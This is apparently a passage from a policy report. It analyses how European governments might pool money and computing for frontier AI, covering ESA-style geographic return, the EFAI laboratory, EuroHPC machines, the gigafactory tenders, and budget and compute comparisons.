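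Schütz argues that Europe should keep at least two suppliers of critical services even at a higher price, which is a reason for several governments to back several small rockets. The argument is weaker for frontier AI. Each developer needs an enormous amount of computing power to reach the frontier, so backing five national champions could easily leave Europe with five models that are well behind.

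### Applying the rule to AI

Some AI spending is easy to share, because different countries can host data centres, employ researchers and carry out university projects. A single training run is much harder to divide. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so they must be close together or linked by very fast connections, and one team has to make decisions for the whole run. Dividing that team to satisfy a quota would repeat the worst of the problems Draghi describes in the space sector. ESA's procurement time of 33 weeks would also do more harm in AI, where a leading model can become outdated in that time.

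Much of the money would also leave Europe. Suppose states A, B and C pay €500 million, €300 million and €200 million into a €1 billion AI programme. If €600 million is spent on imported chips, €400 million is left for contracts in the three states. Dividing that in proportion to their contributions would give A €200 million, B €120 million and C €80 million. Each state would have a return coefficient of 1.0, because ESA's formula counts only contracts placed in member states, but only 40 cents of every euro it paid would go to its own industry.

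Now suppose that €160 million of the €400 million goes on building and running the data centre, €100 million on the central research team, and €140 million on work that can go anywhere, such as safety testing or collecting text in national languages. The coefficients depend heavily on where the two large items go:

| State | Pays in | Receives if A hosts both | Coefficient | Receives if B hosts the data centre | Coefficient |
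|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500m | €260m | 1.30 | €176m | 0.88 |
| B | €300m | €84m | 0.70 | €160m | 1.33 |
| C | €200m | €56m | 0.70 | €64m | 0.80 |

If A hosts both the research team and the data centre, B and C fall below ESA's minimum of 0.8, even if they receive all the work that can move. Putting the data centre in B brings every state up to the minimum without splitting the team or the computers. This arrangement is plausible, since the Centre for Future Generations' plan also separates the researchers from the machines. A might still complain about its share, and B might get less credit for a data centre full of imported chips than for a laboratory under ESA's weighting for technological interest.

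Sedlmayr and Platow propose that space research have sites in several countries but no national quotas for contracts. They admit that smaller states may see this as a transfer to Toulouse and Munich, and that those states would be partly right. An AI programme organised this way would have the same problem, but quotas would help less than they do at ESA. When €600 million of every €1 billion goes to foreign chipmakers, even a perfect return rule can't bring most of a country's contribution back to it, so governments would have to want the AI model itself.

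## Can European governments pool enough money and computing in time?

European governments already pool some money and computers for AI, without copying ESA. They share supercomputers, they are inviting bids for much larger data centres, and in December 2026 seven of them launched a research laboratory. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study of AI investment in the EU, found the data so fragmented that checking an announced total requires distinguishing between different types of financial commitment.

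### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, describes a non-profit laboratory based on open science. It is supposed to keep top researchers in Europe and help create new companies. It will research approaches beyond large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and take on projects that are too slow for venture capital and need too much computing and engineering for a university.

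EFAI is due to start with just over €1 billion. Its founding private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The seven states are "planning" to add 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers (a GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour). Each state's exact commitment is not yet settled, according to Paperjam's *IA*, a Luxembourg news report.

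Companies have promised most of the cash for EFAI and governments would lend computers, which is almost the reverse of ESA, where governments provide the cash and companies do the work.

EFAI very probably grew out of an earlier Franco-German plan. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a public-private non-profit that France, Germany and the Commission intended to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that this "Frontier AI" laboratory would fill a gap in pre-commercial research, attract top talent and produce spin-out companies. Its funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The sponsors, legal character and aims match EFAI's. If EFAI is the same project, it gained five more states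 but launched at least eight months late.

The founders want to set EFAI up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for digital projects shared by several member states. At least three states must apply. The Commission then establishes the consortium by a decision, and no national parliament has to ratify a treaty. An EDIC is a legal person, so it can hire staff and sign contracts in its own name. Its members govern it through an assembly. Companies and countries outside the EU can join if the statutes allow it, but EU member states must keep a majority of the votes. The Commission has promised to speed up approvals, but the EDIC did not yet exist when EFAI launched.

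EFAI resembles one of ESA's optional programmes because only willing states take part. But ESA's participants commit to fixed contributions at the start, which EFAI's governments have not done. They also have not announced anything like ESA's geographic return, so it is unclear what Luxembourg or Poland will get if the researchers work in Paris or Munich.

### The computers Europe has and the ones it plans

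The public computers would probably come from the network that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing joint undertaking, has built with national governments. All the network's working machines are among the world's 500 fastest, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The fastest, JUPITER in Germany, came fifth in November 2026. A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027. The ranking measures speed on scientific calculations, so it is less informative about AI performance, and it omits many private data centres because their owners don't submit them.

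European governments are sharing the cost of EuroHPC's next AI supercomputer, LUMI-AI. EuroHPC awarded the €387.8 million contract in August 2026 (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). EuroHPC and six countries are funding the machine, and Bull, a company owned by the French state, will build it in Finland with AMD chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The Czech Republic is contributing €7.37 million, about 2% of the contract's value. In return, its researchers and companies get access to a machine with roughly ten times the AI performance of the current LUMI (IT4Innovations, 2026, *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers*). So governments will sometimes pay for access to a shared machine that another country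 hosts, though the Czech payment is small.

The planned AI gigafactories are much larger. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven, some with a lower minimum size than earlier plans had set. Three sites need at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each and the other four need at least 75,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Groups of companies will build and run the sites, and EuroHPC and participating states will jointly buy computing time from them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Governments would therefore be large customers, and the owners could sell the remaining time to others.

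The published total is €30 billion. The EU and its member states are supposed to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). But Open Future points out that the only firm EU commitment is about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Together, that would be about €2 billion, a fifth of the public share. Any further EU money depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034. Seven sites of the minimum size would hold 600,000 chips, so €30 billion comes to €50,000 per chip, including the buildings and power supply. At that price, €2 billion would pay for 40,000 chips, about half of one medium-sized site.

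Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. They include five of EFAI's founders, but not Luxembourg or the Netherlands. Before the call opened, EuroHPC JU said that a government's pledge would lapse if no gigafactory was chosen on its territory, though it could support another site. If that still applies, the rule is cruder than geographic return, because a government has to pay only if it gets a whole site. With at most seven sites, at least eleven of the eighteen states could owe nothing unless some sites cross borders.

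EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, was selected in June 2026 to develop an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta released an open model of that size, Llama 3.1, in July 2024. Reaching the target would be an engineering achievement for a European consortium, but it wouldn't by itself put the model at the frontier.

### What 100 million GPU hours can do

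A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running constantly. That is a ninth of the chips in one large gigafactory and nearly half of the roughly 24,000 in JUPITER. Other scientists and companies already rely on JUPITER and its sister computers, so unless the states buy more chips, any computing time they give EFAI must come from those users.

The amount of training this allows depends on the chips. A fast chip of the generation in JUPITER can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on paper, but in a long training run it does useful work at perhaps 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The annual total is then:

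100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Newer chips such as those planned for LUMI-AI would do more work per hour, so the real figure could be several times higher.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. On paper, EFAI's annual allowance would therefore be enough to repeat the training of one such model, with some computing time left over. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 400-billion-parameter model like EUROPA's on 15 trillion fragments of text would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a quarter of that allowance.

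But having enough operations for the training run would not make EFAI a frontier developer. Before training a model, a company runs many smaller experiments to decide how to do it, and some of its larger runs fail. It also has to prepare data, pay scarce engineers and test the result. If people use the model, answering their questions takes computing power every day. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Companies keep the best algorithms secret, so a new laboratory would have to rediscover many of them. Until it did, the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations would produce a weaker model.

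A big training run also needs its chips to work together. To finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months at the assumed speed, EFAI would need about 32,000 chips, more than JUPITER has. An allowance spread over machines in several countries, and over a whole year, is much less useful for one such run than the annual total suggests.

EFAI's allowance is better suited to research. It would cover about 140 experiments a year at a hundredth of that scale, each using a few hundred chips for several weeks. Few universities could afford such experiments, and they fit the founders' stated plan to look for new methods. But if one of those methods worked, someone would have to pay to try it at full scale, and a gigafactory would be the natural place to do that.

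### How the money compares

EFAI's cash budget is small even compared with European space spending. The table shows EFAI's first billion spread evenly over five years and the promised computing time valued at an assumed €2 per GPU hour.

| | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, cash | about €0.2bn | Just over €1bn over five years |
| EFAI, computing time | about €0.2bn | 100 million GPU hours at €2 |
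| ESA's science programme | €0.76bn | €3,787m over five years |
| ESA's whole budget | €8.26bn | 2026 |
| Amazon's capital spending | about €190bn | $220bn planned for 2026 |

The Amazon figure comes from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). At that rate, Amazon spends as much as EFAI's first billion in about two days, and as much as the €30 billion hoped for the gigafactories in about eight weeks. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Amazon also builds warehouses and rents most of its data centres' capacity to customers. EFAI doesn't need to match Amazon's spending to do good research, but a European company or laboratory that wanted to serve hundreds of millions of users would need a budget much closer to Amazon's than to EFAI's.

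European governments could afford more than they have offered. At ESA's ministerial meeting in Bremen, Germany alone pledged €885 million to the agency's exploration programme, more than EFAI's private partners have promised in total. Geographic return probably explains part of the difference. ESA's ministerial meetings also press every government to name a figure in front of the others, which EFAI's founders did not have to do when they launched it.

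Governments and companies are also spending separately. In May 2026 Germany launched its own €125 million programme, Next Frontier AI, to help create frontier laboratories in Europe (TechCentral.ie, *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort*, 2026). Jano Costard, who leads competitions of this kind at SPRIND, the German innovation agency in charge, said that global competition was moving too fast to wait for others. At the Paris summit where EFAI was launched, 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The French company Mistral and ASML also agreed to develop computing capacity for cutting-edge models. Each of these projects has its own aims and owners, so adding their budgets to EFAI's would not produce one large laboratory.

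### Whether it can happen soon enough

Critics of intergovernmental projects can cite much in ESA's history. Its founders took more than five years to ratify the Convention after signing it, although the agency began operating before they finished.

EFAI should be much quicker. It plans to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper, four to seven months after its launch. The wait is well over a year if counted from the Franco-German plan, but still far shorter than ESA's. An EDIC avoids ratification, the slowest step, which is a good answer to the claim that states can't cooperate quickly. But an EDIC doesn't make states decide how much to pay, so EFAI could open on time with a director, an office and very little computing power.

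The gigafactories are a better guide to how long large shared investments take. EuroHPC had hoped to open the call in February 2026 or later, and opened it at the end of July. Bids were originally due on 12 November, with awards expected by early 2027 and construction starting that year, according to CDE Almería, a Spanish university's EU documentation centre. EuroHPC extended the deadline a week before it fell, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists dates of 3 December and 4 February 2027. The Commission wants the sites working by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). That target already looked ambitious before the extension.

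An EU envoy said at the end of November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). That would put the deadline at about May 2028 at the latest, just before the first gigafactories are supposed to open. EFAI would by then have had roughly a year to work. Nobody can date such a deadline precisely, and officials have an interest in making it sound close. But the level Europe must reach to catch up does keep rising while governments negotiate.

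CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, which would multiply it by about 43 over one three-year ESA funding cycle. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. There is reason for some caution, because Kaplan says that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude have typically been too high. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost only about €140 million at €2 per GPU hour. A billion a year is more plausible as the cost of everything around that run. If costs grow at anything like CFG's rate, a budget fixed for five years will cover a steadily smaller share of the cost of developing a frontier model.

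The strongest argument for EFAI as planned is that it isn't trying to win that race. Research that takes ten years to produce results needs steady funding more than it needs funding quickly, and a laboratory exploring alternatives to language models can still succeed if an American company releases a better chatbot. Five years of private funding is a decent start.

EFAI would have less time than a laboratory in a neglected field, because the largest American companies already work on all the research priorities reported in February: reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), AI agents, robotics and "world models" that learn how their surroundings behave. And because EFAI plans to do open science, those companies could use its discoveries as soon as it published them, on far more chips than it has. Europe would still gain trained researchers and perhaps some successful start-ups.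 But a government worried about being cut off from American models would have to wait until someone in Europe had the computing power to turn the research into a European model.
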